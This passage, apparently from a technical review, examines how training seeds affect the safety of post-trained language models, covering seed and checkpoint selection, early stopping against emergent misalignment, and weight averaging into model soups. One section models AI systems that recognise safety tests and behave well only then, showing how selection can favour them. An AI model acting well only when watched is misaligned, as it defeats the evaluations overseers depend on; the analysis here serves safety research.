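where v_k is the variance of the maximum of k standard normal draws, about 0.45 for k = 5. In the example with separate prompts, the standard deviation falls from 2.1 points to 1.9 with 200 prompts and to 1.5 with 3,000. About one winner in four would still be less safe than the recipe's average with 200 prompts, and about one in fifteen with 3,000. Seed selection mainly moves the average, and developers who follow the same procedure would still ship noticeably different models.

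### Do seeds differ enough to be worth choosing among?

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) gave an influential demonstration of choosing among seeds in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT 625 times on each of three language tasks and 225 times on a fourth, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of one small final layer. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the best run scored 77.3%, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model. They chose that run and reported its score on the same 277 validation examples, so the gain is somewhat inflated. Some of the advantage was probably real, though, because one set of starting weights ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last.

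Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, defends training a model with several seeds and keeping the best one. He argues that the seed is a setting like the learning rate, so developers who want the best model should tune it too, and those who fix a single arbitrary seed will underestimate what the method can do. He does object when researchers vary only the seed and use the resulting scores to claim that one type of model beats another. Of the 85 papers he reviewed, 12 used seeds to select a model, 24 relied on one fixed seed, and 24 made the kind of comparison he considers risky.

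*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) casts serious doubt on tuning the seed. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and split its test set into two halves. After full training, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, and the single best run was no better than average. The runs made different mistakes but were almost equally good, so choosing among them would fit the seed to the test set without improving the model.

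To separate real variance from noise, Jordan subtracts from the observed variance of the scores the amount that would arise if each run's errors on different examples were independent coin flips. In the notation used here,

$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left[\mathrm{Var}(s) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(r_j)\right]$$

where r_j is 1 if a run fails on test item j and 0 otherwise, and both variances are taken across runs. The last column of the table applies the formula for the real share of the winner's lead to his results.

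| Training | Spread on the test set (points) | Estimated true spread (points) | Real share of the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 4 passes through the data | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| Image classifier, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Dodge and colleagues used BERT-large, whose fine-tuning was unstable enough for different seeds to produce models of very different quality. Bethard's advice therefore works when the true spread between seeds is large compared with the noise, and it is useless for training like Jordan's 64-pass runs. A developer can apply the same formula to several seeds before deciding whether to choose among them, although an estimate from only five seeds will be very rough.

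Safety tests probably resemble Jordan's exceptions more than his main result. He also found a much larger true spread when the test images were of a different kind from the training images, though he has no explanation for it. For a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, the spread was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Jailbreaks are also unlike most preference-tuning data, and Chang and colleagues found a spread between post-training seeds far larger than the noise in their 60,000 answers per model. There are therefore probably real safety differences between seeds to select on, at least in small models.

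The same team tested three DPO seeds on OLMo 2 1B. A developer choosing among them using only HarmBench's plain harmful requests would have picked seed 1, whose refusal rate was 1.6 points above the three-seed average. Its refusal rate was also above average on harmful prompts not used in the choice, by 3.5 points on HarmBench's jailbreaks, 1.9 on SORRY-Bench and 1.4 on StrongREJECT. However, seed 1 also refused more harmless requests than the other two seeds. One choice among three models is far too little data to estimate a typical gain.

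Developers already choose among seeds. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues trained the supervised stage with five seeds for the 8-billion-parameter model and three for the 70-billion-parameter model. Average scores on general tests ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for the smaller model and from 70.0 to 72.6 for the larger. The team kept the best run at each size, after finding that averaging the runs' weights did about as well. Choosing the best seed made much more difference for the larger model, although three runs are too few to show whether its spread is typical. These scores measure general performance before preference tuning, so they support choosing among seeds but don't show how it affects safety.

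Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. This training makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They varied the schedule of the learning rate (the size of each training step) and looked for runs that had learned the financial data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The largest improvement in behavior shrank steadily as they evaluated more answers, and they found no run that was clearly better. The runs differed in schedule rather than seed, but a developer comparing seeds on a small test could be misled in the same way.

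### How far winners are overstated

Hu and Tang tested the selection formula in experiments where a Qwen model proposes four rewrites of its instructions, scores them on a small set of tasks and keeps the best if it beats the current version. They also scored candidates on 600 separate items to measure how much of each winner's lead was real. With 16 selection items, the real share of the lead ranged from 1% to 51% across nine settings. The version of the formula that assumes normal distributions predicted this share with an average error of 0.064.

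The formula made the scores look more reliable than they were when some rewrites were catastrophically bad. A few terrible candidates make the overall spread large but do little to show which of the good candidates is best. Training runs can fail in the same way. On the three smaller BERT tasks, some of Dodge and colleagues' runs were only about as accurate as always guessing the most frequent label. A developer should leave such runs out before estimating σ_t.

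The same inflation occurs whenever someone reports the best of several noisy scores. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran standard classifiers on 2,047 tabular datasets and compared the best of ten seeds with a clean procedure. Picking the best seed raised the reported AUC, a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, by 0.045 on average and in 92% of datasets. The effect had disappeared in datasets with 5,000 rows. That fits the formula, in which inflation disappears as the test set grows, but it also means that there were almost no real differences between these seeds.

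Choosing among checkpoints of a single run has a similar problem. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026), by a different team from the one that trained the 150 models, examined 75 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and commonsense questions. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points of accuracy. The researchers then split the test questions in half and picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points (interval −0.22 to +0.34) on the other.

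In 60 of the mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 310 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on separate questions by 0.32 points, but that checkpoint was still no better than the last one. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was about 0.7 points worse than keeping the last one. A lower loss does not always mean better behaviour, so developers should not use the preference-tuning loss as a substitute for safety tests.

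*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examines the decision to replace a model already in use. In five collections of datasets, none involving language models, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates improved the validation score but brought no improvement on untouched data. This share was 38–64% for validation gains of half a point or less and at most 4% for gains above two points.

His remedy uses cross-fitting, which means splitting the data into three parts, choosing the candidate on two of them, testing it on the third, and repeating until each part has been used for testing. He then accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a fixed margin. In the main tests, this cut false improvements to at most 1.7% of accepted updates. Cross-fitting would suit a developer who has too few harmful prompts for a large audit set, since every prompt can be used for both choosing and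 testing. The margin matters more when the chosen seed would replace a model that users already have than when all the seeds are new. With new seeds, the developer has to pick one anyway, and picking by a noisy but unbiased score is on average no worse than picking at random.

Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and final versions on a small audit set of 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. That error is larger than any real gain in the five-seed example, so an audit of a few dozen prompts would provide almost no evidence of whether selection had worked.

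### Early stopping and emergent misalignment

Choosing among checkpoints can work well when they differ for a systematic reason. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task behaves badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on code with security flaws and, separately, on secure code as a control. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

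They used two seeds for each model, and the results depended surprisingly strongly on the seed. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, scored on average 3.1 points worse than its control with one seed and 4.4 points worse with the other. Two seeds are very few, and a significant result with only one of them doesn't prove that the two runs differ. The models were also trained by supervised fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data rather than by preference tuning. Still, the results suggest that safety can vary between seeds in models hundreds of times larger than those used for the 2.1-point estimate.

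The misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the coding task. The researchers looked for the latest checkpoint at which alignment was not significantly worse than in the control. In five of the seven cases with misalignment, that checkpoint had at least 90% of the final skill at the task. The right stopping point varied with the seed, so one found on one run may be too late for another. Qwen3-235B could train for 24 steps and reach 96.6% of its final skill with one seed, but only for 12 steps and 75.1% with the other.

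The selection formula can explain the contrast with the mathematics runs. If accuracy moves up and down around a plateau late in training, the best checkpoint's lead is mostly luck. In one of the DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, though, alignment stayed close to the control's for the first 8 of 40 steps and then fell sharply, so early and late checkpoints really were different. The published success rate is probably somewhat too high, because the same benchmark was used both to pick the checkpoints and to judge them, and because a checkpoint that is "not significantly worse" can still be slightly worse.

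### Winners that refuse too much

If the developer ranks seeds by attack success rate alone, selection favours models that refuse more of everything. When one quantity falls through selection, a correlated one moves with it by

$$\text{rise in over-refusal} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{over}}}{\sigma_t} \times \text{real gain}$$

where ρ is the correlation across seeds between compliance with jailbreaks and compliance with harmless requests, and σ_over is the spread in over-refusal. With Chang and colleagues' values of about 0.7 and 1.9 points and a real gain of 2.3 points, the winner would refuse about 1.4 points more harmless requests than the average seed. Part of the correlation may come from the judge's mistakes, in which case the side effect is smaller.

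A cap on over-refusal limits this, but it also reduces the gain. At a fixed level of over-refusal, the remaining spread in attack success rate is 2.1 × √(1 − 0.7²), or 1.5 points. Choosing the safest of five seeds would then lower the attack success rate by at most 1.7 points instead of 2.4, even with perfect measurement. The smaller figure is a fairer estimate of the benefit of seed selection, because a developer who only wants more refusals can get them without training five models.

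Selection can also favour a model because the judge correctly labels its style of refusal more often. Testing on more prompts does not reduce this error, because it recurs whenever a prompt draws the same style of answer. An audit with a different judge or some human labels might reveal it.

### Attacks that the selection set leaves out

The chosen model still comes from the same base model as the rejected ones and shares most of their weaknesses. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of their jailbreak prompts that worked best against one model and tried them on a version post-trained with a different seed. The second model complied 99.4% as often as the first. An attacker who had found strong prompts for a rejected model could use them almost as successfully on the chosen one.

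The best attack template can still change from seed to seed, so a selection set with few templates could favor a model that resists those in particular. If a developer selects on one family of attacks but cares about another, the expected gain on the second is the gain on the first multiplied by the slope relating the two across seeds. That slope is well above zero when seeds differ mostly in how readily they refuse in general, as it appears to be for the three OLMo seeds. Nobody has measured it for new kinds of attack on models chosen by seed.

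A model that looks safe on one test can still fail under other conditions, as Schreiber and Goldstein found with two models whose training they stopped early. Both models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, passed the same alignment benchmark with neutral prompts. With adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 deteriorated about as much as its control, and the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned model.

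### Models that behave well only during tests

A harder problem would arise if some training runs produced a model that recognises safety tests and behaves well only then. Such a model passes for the wrong reason, and a selection rule cannot tell it from a safe one. Let q be the share of runs that produce such models, assume that they always pass, and let p be the share of other runs that pass. By Bayes' rule, their share among the models that pass is

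$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,p}$$

If 5% of runs produce deceptive models that always pass the test, and half of the other runs pass, then deceptive models make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or 9.5%, of the runs that pass, nearly double their share before filtering. A stricter test that only a fifth of the other runs pass would raise the share to 21%, because it removes more of the ordinary models and still keeps all of the deceptive ones.

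Keeping only the best of k seeds is stricter still. Suppose each seed has probability q of producing a test-recognising model, and such a model always gets the top score. One will then be selected with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 5%, this is 23% for five seeds and 64% for twenty. These figures are worst cases, and the 5% is invented. If the behaviour comes from the data or the base model, it will appear in nearly all seeds or none, and choosing among them will make no difference. Still, the calculation shows that a better score on one recognisable test does not always mean a safer model, and that an audit set helps here only if the model cannot detect that it is a test.

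### Choosing by a test and training against it

Seed selection, like training against the safety test, makes a good score on that test weaker evidence of safety. The winner's selection score is no longer an independent measurement, which is why the winner needs an audit. But picking one of a few finished models optimizes for the test far less than training against it does.

The pressure has an exact limit. Let u be the share of the recipe's possible models that score worse than a given model. That model wins if the other k − 1 seeds all score worse, so selection multiplies its probability by k u^(k−1), which is never more than k. For the winner, the average of ln u is −1/k. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of winners and the distribution of ordinary runs is therefore

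$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln k - \frac{k-1}{k}$$

with equality when no two models can tie. The limit is 0.81 for five seeds and only 3.6 for a hundred. Training against the test has no such ceiling, because each update changes the weights in whatever direction improves the score and can reach models that the recipe would practically never produce by chance. Best-of-k selection can only return a model that one ordinary run might have produced.

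This reply is sound, but the limit is too loose to remove the worry about rare bad models, since it allows a 5% risk to rise to 23%. The limit also covers only one round of selection. If the developer sees the scores, edits the training data, trains five more seeds and returns to the same test, the selection pressure adds up, and the edits can make the recipe produce models it did not produce before.

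Hu and Tang's loops suggest how quickly scores become inflated when the same selection items are reused. After 11 to 20 rounds with the same 16 items, the current version's score on them was about 14 points above its accuracy on separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1.7 points. Those loops rewrote instructions to improve accuracy, so the numbers will not transfer directly to seeds and safety. A developer who expects to select repeatedly would still benefit from a large selection set and a separate audit set for each round.

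## How averaging weights works, and when it fails

Weight averaging combines several saved models into one, instead of keeping one trained model and discarding the rest as seed selection does. The developer sets each weight in the new model to the average of that weight's values in the saved models. The new model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. However, a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so averaging two good models can produce a bad one.

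### Three ways to average

Let θ_t be the weights that a training run saves at checkpoint t. The average of the last N checkpoints is

$$\hat\theta_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\theta_{T-i}$$

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea of averaging weights back to Ruppert (1988) and Polyak (1990). Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues revived it for deep learning in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). They kept the learning rate constant or cycled it late in training, so the run kept moving among good models instead of settling on one, and then averaged the weights of the models it passed through.

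An exponential moving average updates at every step and gradually forgets old weights:

$$m_t = \lambda\, m_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

Here t counts training steps, m_t is the average after step t, and λ is a number slightly below 1. With λ = 0.999, half of the weight falls on roughly the last 700 steps. This can cause trouble in a short preference-tuning run, because if the average starts from the initial model, that model still makes up 37% (0.999^1000) of the average after 1,000 steps. The averaged model may then refuse more like the initial model than the tuned one.

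A model soup averages the final weights θ_m of M separate runs:

$$\theta_S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m$$

The name "soup" comes from *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), whose runs differed in learning rate and other settings as well as the seed. In a soup meant to reduce seed variance, only the seed differs. Developers who train adapters should merge each one into the full weights before averaging, because the change an adapter makes is the product of two matrices, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products.

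### What each average can cancel

Suppose that a run's attack success rate at a late checkpoint is the recipe's average plus a lasting shift from the seed, with variance σ_a² across seeds, and jitter from checkpoint to checkpoint, with variance σ_ε². If averaging weights also averages the shifts and the jitter, and the jitter is independent between checkpoints, the variance between final models is as follows.

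| Model | Variance of its attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Final checkpoint of one run | σ_a² + σ_ε² |
| Average of N late checkpoints of one run | σ_a² + σ_ε²/N |
| Soup of M final checkpoints | (σ_a² + σ_ε²)/M |
| Soup of M runs, each averaged over N checkpoints | (σ_a² + σ_ε²/N)/M |

Neither averaging late checkpoints nor using an exponential moving average removes the seed's lasting shift. Only the soup averages over seeds. Suppose, for illustration, that jitter makes up a quarter of the variance behind the 2.1-point spread between post-training seeds. Averaging five checkpoints of each run would reduce the spread to 1.9 points, while a soup of four seeds would reduce it to 1.05. Jitter would have to make up most of the variance for checkpoint averaging to come close to the soup.

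Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, derive the factor of N for weight noise in pretraining, assuming that nearby checkpoints have roughly independent noise. To test how well averaging smooths a run, they measured the rank correlation between a model's score on each of 14 benchmarks and how long it had trained. Averaging the last four checkpoints raised this correlation on 13 of them, for example from 0.24 to 0.75 on the reading test RACE. They also describe a reduction in variance between runs, but those runs used different training data, so we can't use this result to draw conclusions about seeds.

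Smoothing may achieve little when a run's learning rate falls to near zero, because the last steps are too small to cause much jitter. Izmailov and colleagues found that an exponential moving average did about as well as ordinary training with a decaying learning rate.

### Expanding around the mean weights

The table assumes that an averaged model behaves like the average of its ingredients. A Taylor expansion shows when that holds. Let g(θ) be the attack success rate of a model with weights θ, measured with random sampling so that it varies smoothly with the weights. Let δ_m = θ_m − θ_S be the distance from the soup to ingredient m. Then

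$$g(\theta_m) \approx g(\theta_S) + \nabla g(\theta_S)^\top\delta_m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_m^\top H\,\delta_m$$

where ∇g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, both taken at the soup. The distances δ_m add up to zero by construction, so the gradient terms cancel when one averages over the ingredients. Rearranging gives

$$g(\theta_S) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g(\theta_m) \;-\; \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta_m^\top H\,\delta_m$$

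To first order, the soup's attack success rate is therefore the mean of its ingredients' rates. If the seeds are independent and each rate has variance σ², the mean has variance σ²/M. With σ = 2.1 points and M = 4, the standard deviation falls from 2.1 points to about 1.05. If the rates are normally distributed, the chance of getting a model whose attack success rate is at least 3 points above the recipe's average falls from about 8% to 0.2%.

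Soups and seed selection therefore offer different benefits. In the earlier example with 3,000 test prompts, picking the safest of five seeds lowered the attack success rate by 2.3 points on average and left a spread of 1.5 points between developers. A soup of the same five seeds would leave the average unchanged and cut the spread to 0.9 points. The same argument applies to over-refusal, so a soup has no built-in tendency to refuse more. A soup also doesn't need a selection set, because there is no seed to choose.

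### Why the second-order term helps the loss but not always safety

Training seeks a minimum of the loss, and near a minimum the loss curves upwards or is flat in every direction. For the training loss, the term with H is therefore usually positive, and subtracting it puts the soup below the average of its ingredients. For independent seeds with covariance matrix Σ, the expected size of this bonus is

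$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

Averaging two seeds gives half of the largest possible gain, and averaging four gives three quarters. The gain can be large when the models being averaged are far from the bottom of the loss valley. In one of Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier trained at a constant learning rate had an accuracy of about 65% at each checkpoint, while averaging the checkpoints' weights produced a model with 81.7% accuracy.

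Preference tuning doesn't minimise the attack success rate on unseen jailbreaks, so that rate may not curve upwards as a function of the weights. Suppose the probability that a model complies with a prompt is σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and z depends linearly on the weights. The table shows the effect of averaging the weights of models trained with two different seeds.

| Prompt | z for the two seeds | Compliance of the two seeds | Mean compliance | Compliance of the averaged model |
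|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually refused | −3 and −1 | 5% and 27% | 16% | 12% |
| Near the threshold | −1 and 1 | 27% and 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Usually answered | 1 and 3 | 73% and 95% | 84% | 88% |

The averaged model's refusal probability is closer to 0 or 1 than its ingredients', so it is safer on prompts that they mostly refuse and less safe on prompts that they mostly answer. In a real network, z is also nonlinear in the weights, which adds curvature of unknown sign. The expansion therefore predicts a smaller spread between soups, but not a lower average attack success rate.

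### Errors that all the seeds share

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, split the expected squared error of an averaged model into four parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov} + O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

The bias is the error that remains in the average prediction of all the models the procedure could produce. The variance measures how much one model's predictions scatter around that average, and the covariance measures how far two ingredients deviate from it together. The last term, locality, grows with the squared distance between the ingredients and their mean, and accounts for the error from treating averaged weights as averaged predictions.

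The covariance explains why Ramé and colleagues prefer separate runs. Checkpoints of one run share the order of the examples and most of their history, so their errors are similar and averaging removes little of them. Models post-trained from the same base model with different seeds all share that base model's deviation from the recipe's average, so a soup of four reduces the total standard deviation only from 3.4 points to 2.9. Averaging the scores of four tuned copies has the same limit. Similarly, if a developer repeats only DPO from a single fine-tuned model, the soup averages over the DPO seeds but keeps whatever shift the fine-tuning seed caused.

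Averaging doesn't reduce bias. Ramé and colleagues illustrate this with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour helps predict the label in training but is misleading in the test. Every model learns to rely on colour, so averaging fails. A jailbreak that works on every seed is a similar case. Averaging can reduce variance, and this should matter more for jailbreaks, which are often unlike the training data. Ramé and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that variance grows as test inputs become less like that data. But Chang and colleagues found that a new post-training seed hardly changes which prompts break a model, so averaging can steady a model's overall tendency to refuse much more than it can repair particular weaknesses.

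### Testing the line between two models

The expansion holds only if the ingredients are close enough together. Researchers check this by evaluating models along the straight line between two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss L on this line rises above a straight interpolation between the two ends:

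$$\text{barrier} = \max_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured error instead of loss at 30 points on each line and treated a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

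*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) ran this test on two seeds of one fine-tuning recipe. Its model, Laya, has 421 million parameters and answers multiple-choice questions without writing text. Both seeds scored 92.6% on 743 questions. The lowest score at the nine points between them was 91.9%, a barrier of 0.7 percentage points (interval 0.1 to 1.5). This is weak evidence of a real dip, because the difference is only five questions and picking the lowest of nine noisy scores exaggerates any fall. The lowest score was also next to one end, at α = 0.1, while a barrier between two valleys would usually peak nearer the middle. Two seeds of another recipe had a barrier of 0.1 points (−0.6 to 0.8).

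In its individual decisions, the midpoint model is a compromise between the two seeds, as the expansion predicts. The seeds disagreed on 8.3% of 1,065 decisions, while the midpoint disagreed with one seed on 4.2% and with the other on 4.7%. If the midpoint had always matched at least one seed, these two rates would add up to exactly 8.3%. They add up to 8.9%, so the midpoint gave an answer that neither seed gave on at most 0.6% of decisions.

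Khan and colleagues also made soups from four seeds of the first recipe. The soup of all four scored 0.3 points above the average of its members (−0.6 to 1.3), which is consistent with no gain. The soups of two seeds from the other recipe improved by 1.1 points (0.6 to 1.7). All of these results are for accuracy rather than refusals, and the soups share members, so we can't tell from their scores whether the variance between independent soups falls by a factor of M.

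### Why a shared base model matters

Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights with different data orders. For all but the smallest network, error rose to the level of random guessing along the straight line between the two copies' weights. To keep this rise small, the copies had to share the first 1.5–3% of training on CIFAR-10 and the first 16–20% on ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the rise was just as small when the copies trained for the full length after splitting, so having less time to drift apart wasn't the reason.

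Models fine-tuned from the same base model share all of its pretraining. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that such models stay in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, and close together in weight space. In Khan and colleagues' models, fine-tuning moved the weights by only 0.44% of their overall size, and models trained with two different seeds ended up only 0.47% apart.

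Separate pretraining runs have no such common ground. A network's hidden units can swap places without changing what it computes, so two runs may learn the same feature in different positions. The effect on averaging can be seen in the toy model of refusals, where h is 1 if the request is harmful, w is 1 if it contains an alarming word, and the model refuses with probability σ(score − 2). Suppose two models each have two hidden units, one for h and one for w, and both models rely only on h.

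| Model | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | h | w | 4 and 0 | 4h |
| B | w | h | 0 and 4 | 4h |
| Average | (h + w)/2 | (h + w)/2 | 2 and 2 | 2h + 2w |

A and B are the same function, and each refuses 88% of jailbreaks without alarming words. Their average refuses only 50% of those jailbreaks, and it refuses the harmless question about killing a process 50% of the time instead of 12%. On the training prompts, where h and w are always equal, averaging changes nothing, and the training loss is flat along the whole line from A to B. A line test that measured only this loss would miss the damage, so a developer who plans to average models for safety should also measure attack success and over-refusal along the line.

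In large networks, averaging mismatched units usually damages ordinary performance too. Researchers can sometimes remove the barrier by reordering one model's units to match the other's. Reusing the pretraining seed is unlikely to prevent the barrier, since Frankle and colleagues' pairs of networks shared their starting weights and still had barriers. In practice, the models in a soup therefore have to come from one base model, so averaging them can't remove the variation between pretraining runs.

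### Fine-tuned models that fall into clusters

A shared base model doesn't always prevent barriers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the output layer. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models did similarly well on ordinary test sentences, but some failed on the HANS diagnostic set, where two sentences can share all their words and still differ in meaning.

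There were no barriers between models that did well on HANS, or between models that did badly, but the loss on ordinary sentences rose along the line between a model from one group and a model from the other. One cluster was sensitive to sentence structure, while the other treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. Similar clusters appeared in a task about duplicate questions. Models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as training went on, so longer training would not have brought the groups together. Reordering the units didn't help either, because they were already aligned according to a standard matching method.

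If preference tuning also produced two clusters, for example one that refuses prompts with alarming words and one that refuses prompts with harmful intent, larger soups would be more likely to mix them. If a fifth of seeds fell into the smaller cluster, a soup of two random seeds would mix clusters 32% of the time and a soup of four 59% of the time. When a soup mixed clusters, the first-order prediction would fail, and the soup could be worse than every ingredient.

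This may be rare in preference tuning, because tuning starts from a model that usually already refuses, whereas BERT had to learn its task with a new output layer. Chang and colleagues' copies of one base model also had nearly identical patterns of weakness, which would be surprising if they used two very different strategies for refusing. But none of these line tests measured refusals, and similar behaviour in two models doesn't prove that the weights between them are safe.

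Wortsman and colleagues found barriers mainly between models trained at high learning rates. They offer a partial remedy, the greedy soup. The developer ranks the models on a validation set, starts with the best one, and adds each of the others only if the average doesn't get worse. In one experiment, averaging 72 image classifiers gave an accuracy of 80.0%, slightly below the best single model's 80.4%, while a greedy soup of five reached 81.0%. The gains on text tasks were smaller. With BERT, the greedy soup beat the best single model by 0.7 and 0.5 points on two tasks and didn't improve on it in the other two. Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters like the ones they found may explain why averaging does less well on text.

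A greedy soup has the same problems as seed selection, because the developer again chooses models by their scores. It therefore needs the same cap on over-refusal and the same separate audit.

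## What averaging has done to safety in experiments

In theory, safety should vary about √M times less among soups of M seeds than among single models. A direct test would train, say, twenty models from one starting point, combine them into five separate soups of four, and compare the spread of attack success rates among the soups with the spread among the twenty models. No published study appears to have done this for preference tuning. Researchers have averaged models for other reasons, though, and some of their results bear on safety.

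### Soups of fine-tuning seeds

Lambert and colleagues ran the most relevant averaging experiment, because the models they averaged differed only in the seed. They averaged the weights of Tülu 3 models after supervised fine-tuning and compared the best averaged model at each size with each individual run. The scores are averages over the team's twelve tests.

| Model | Scores of the single seeds | Seeds in the best soup | Mean of those seeds | Best soup |
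|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 59.8, 59.8, 59.8, 59.9, 60.1 | 59.9 and 60.1 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| 70 billion parameters | 70.0, 71.8, 72.6 | 70.0 and 72.6 | 71.3 | 72.5 |

Including the worst seed did surprisingly little harm to the larger model's best soup. The soup scored 1.2 points above the mean of its two ingredients and almost matched the better one. Some of that lead may be luck, because the team reported the best soup it found, and three seeds allow four soups (five seeds allow 26).

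This is evidence about general performance. Safety is only one of the twelve scores, so a safety change of 2.1 points, the estimated standard deviation between post-training seeds in small models, would move the average by less than 0.2 points. A soup could therefore be noticeably safer or less safe than its ingredients without visibly changing the average. The comparison also can't show the spread between soups, because it includes only one soup for each size. It was also made before preference tuning.

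### Averages within preference tuning

At least one released model is an average of checkpoints from preference tuning. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish language model tuned with DPO-Positive, a version of DPO that adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. The team merged three models from different phases of one run. Averaging them with equal weights gave the best results on Polish benchmarks, ahead of two more elaborate merging methods.

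The run had a constant learning rate, so its checkpoints probably kept moving until the end, and averaging has the most jitter to remove in that case. But all three averaged checkpoints came from the same run, so any lasting shift from its seed would remain in the average. Ociepa and colleagues also write that their alignment work focused on style rather than safety. Their experiment therefore measures neither the level of safety nor its spread.

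Larger developers average models too. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes averaging models at the reward-model, supervised and DPO stages, and Google's report on Gemma 2 from the same year describes a similar practice. Both developers averaged models from runs with different settings, not just different seeds, so this was not a test of seed variance either.

Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, measured something closer to safety. They trained an adapter for Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, and saved 29 checkpoints from the run. They then tried plain averages and averages that gave more weight to checkpoints with a low training loss:

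$$w_x = \frac{\phi_x}{\sum_i \phi_i}, \qquad \phi_x = \frac{p^{\,q^{\mathrm{pos}(x)}}}{\ell_x}$$

Here w_x is the weight of checkpoint x, ℓ_x is its training loss, and pos(x) is its rank by loss, starting from 0 for the lowest. The constants p < 1 and q > 1 make the weights fall faster than the losses alone would make them fall.

The table shows the results for five checkpoints saved 3,000 steps apart. TruthfulQA consists of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, and ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements for testing hate-speech detection. The overall score weights the two equally, and higher is better.

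| Model | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA (two versions) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 51.3 | 29.0 and 45.8 | 44.4 |
| Final checkpoint | 55.5 | 32.4 and 51.0 | 48.6 |
| Plain average | 55.5 | 33.5 and 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Best weighted average | 55.4 | 34.5 and 51.4 | 49.2 |

All of the improvement came from TruthfulQA. On ToxiGen, the plain average matched the final checkpoint, and the best weighted average scored lower by about one question in a thousand. Neither test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests or resists jailbreaks.

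Even the overall gain of 0.6 points is probably an overestimate, because Yu and Choi tried several numbers of checkpoints, kept the best merges and then varied the weighting, all on the benchmarks they report. The three other merging methods they tried on this model all scored below the final checkpoint, by 0.3% to 2.1% of its score.

If the checkpoints' jitter is independent, uneven weights also reduce variance less than equal weights do, because the variance of a weighted average is Σw² times that of one checkpoint. With p = 0.7, equal losses and, for illustration, q = 2, five checkpoints would get weights of 47%, 33%, 16%, 4% and 0.2%. That average would remove as much jitter as a plain average of 2.8 checkpoints.

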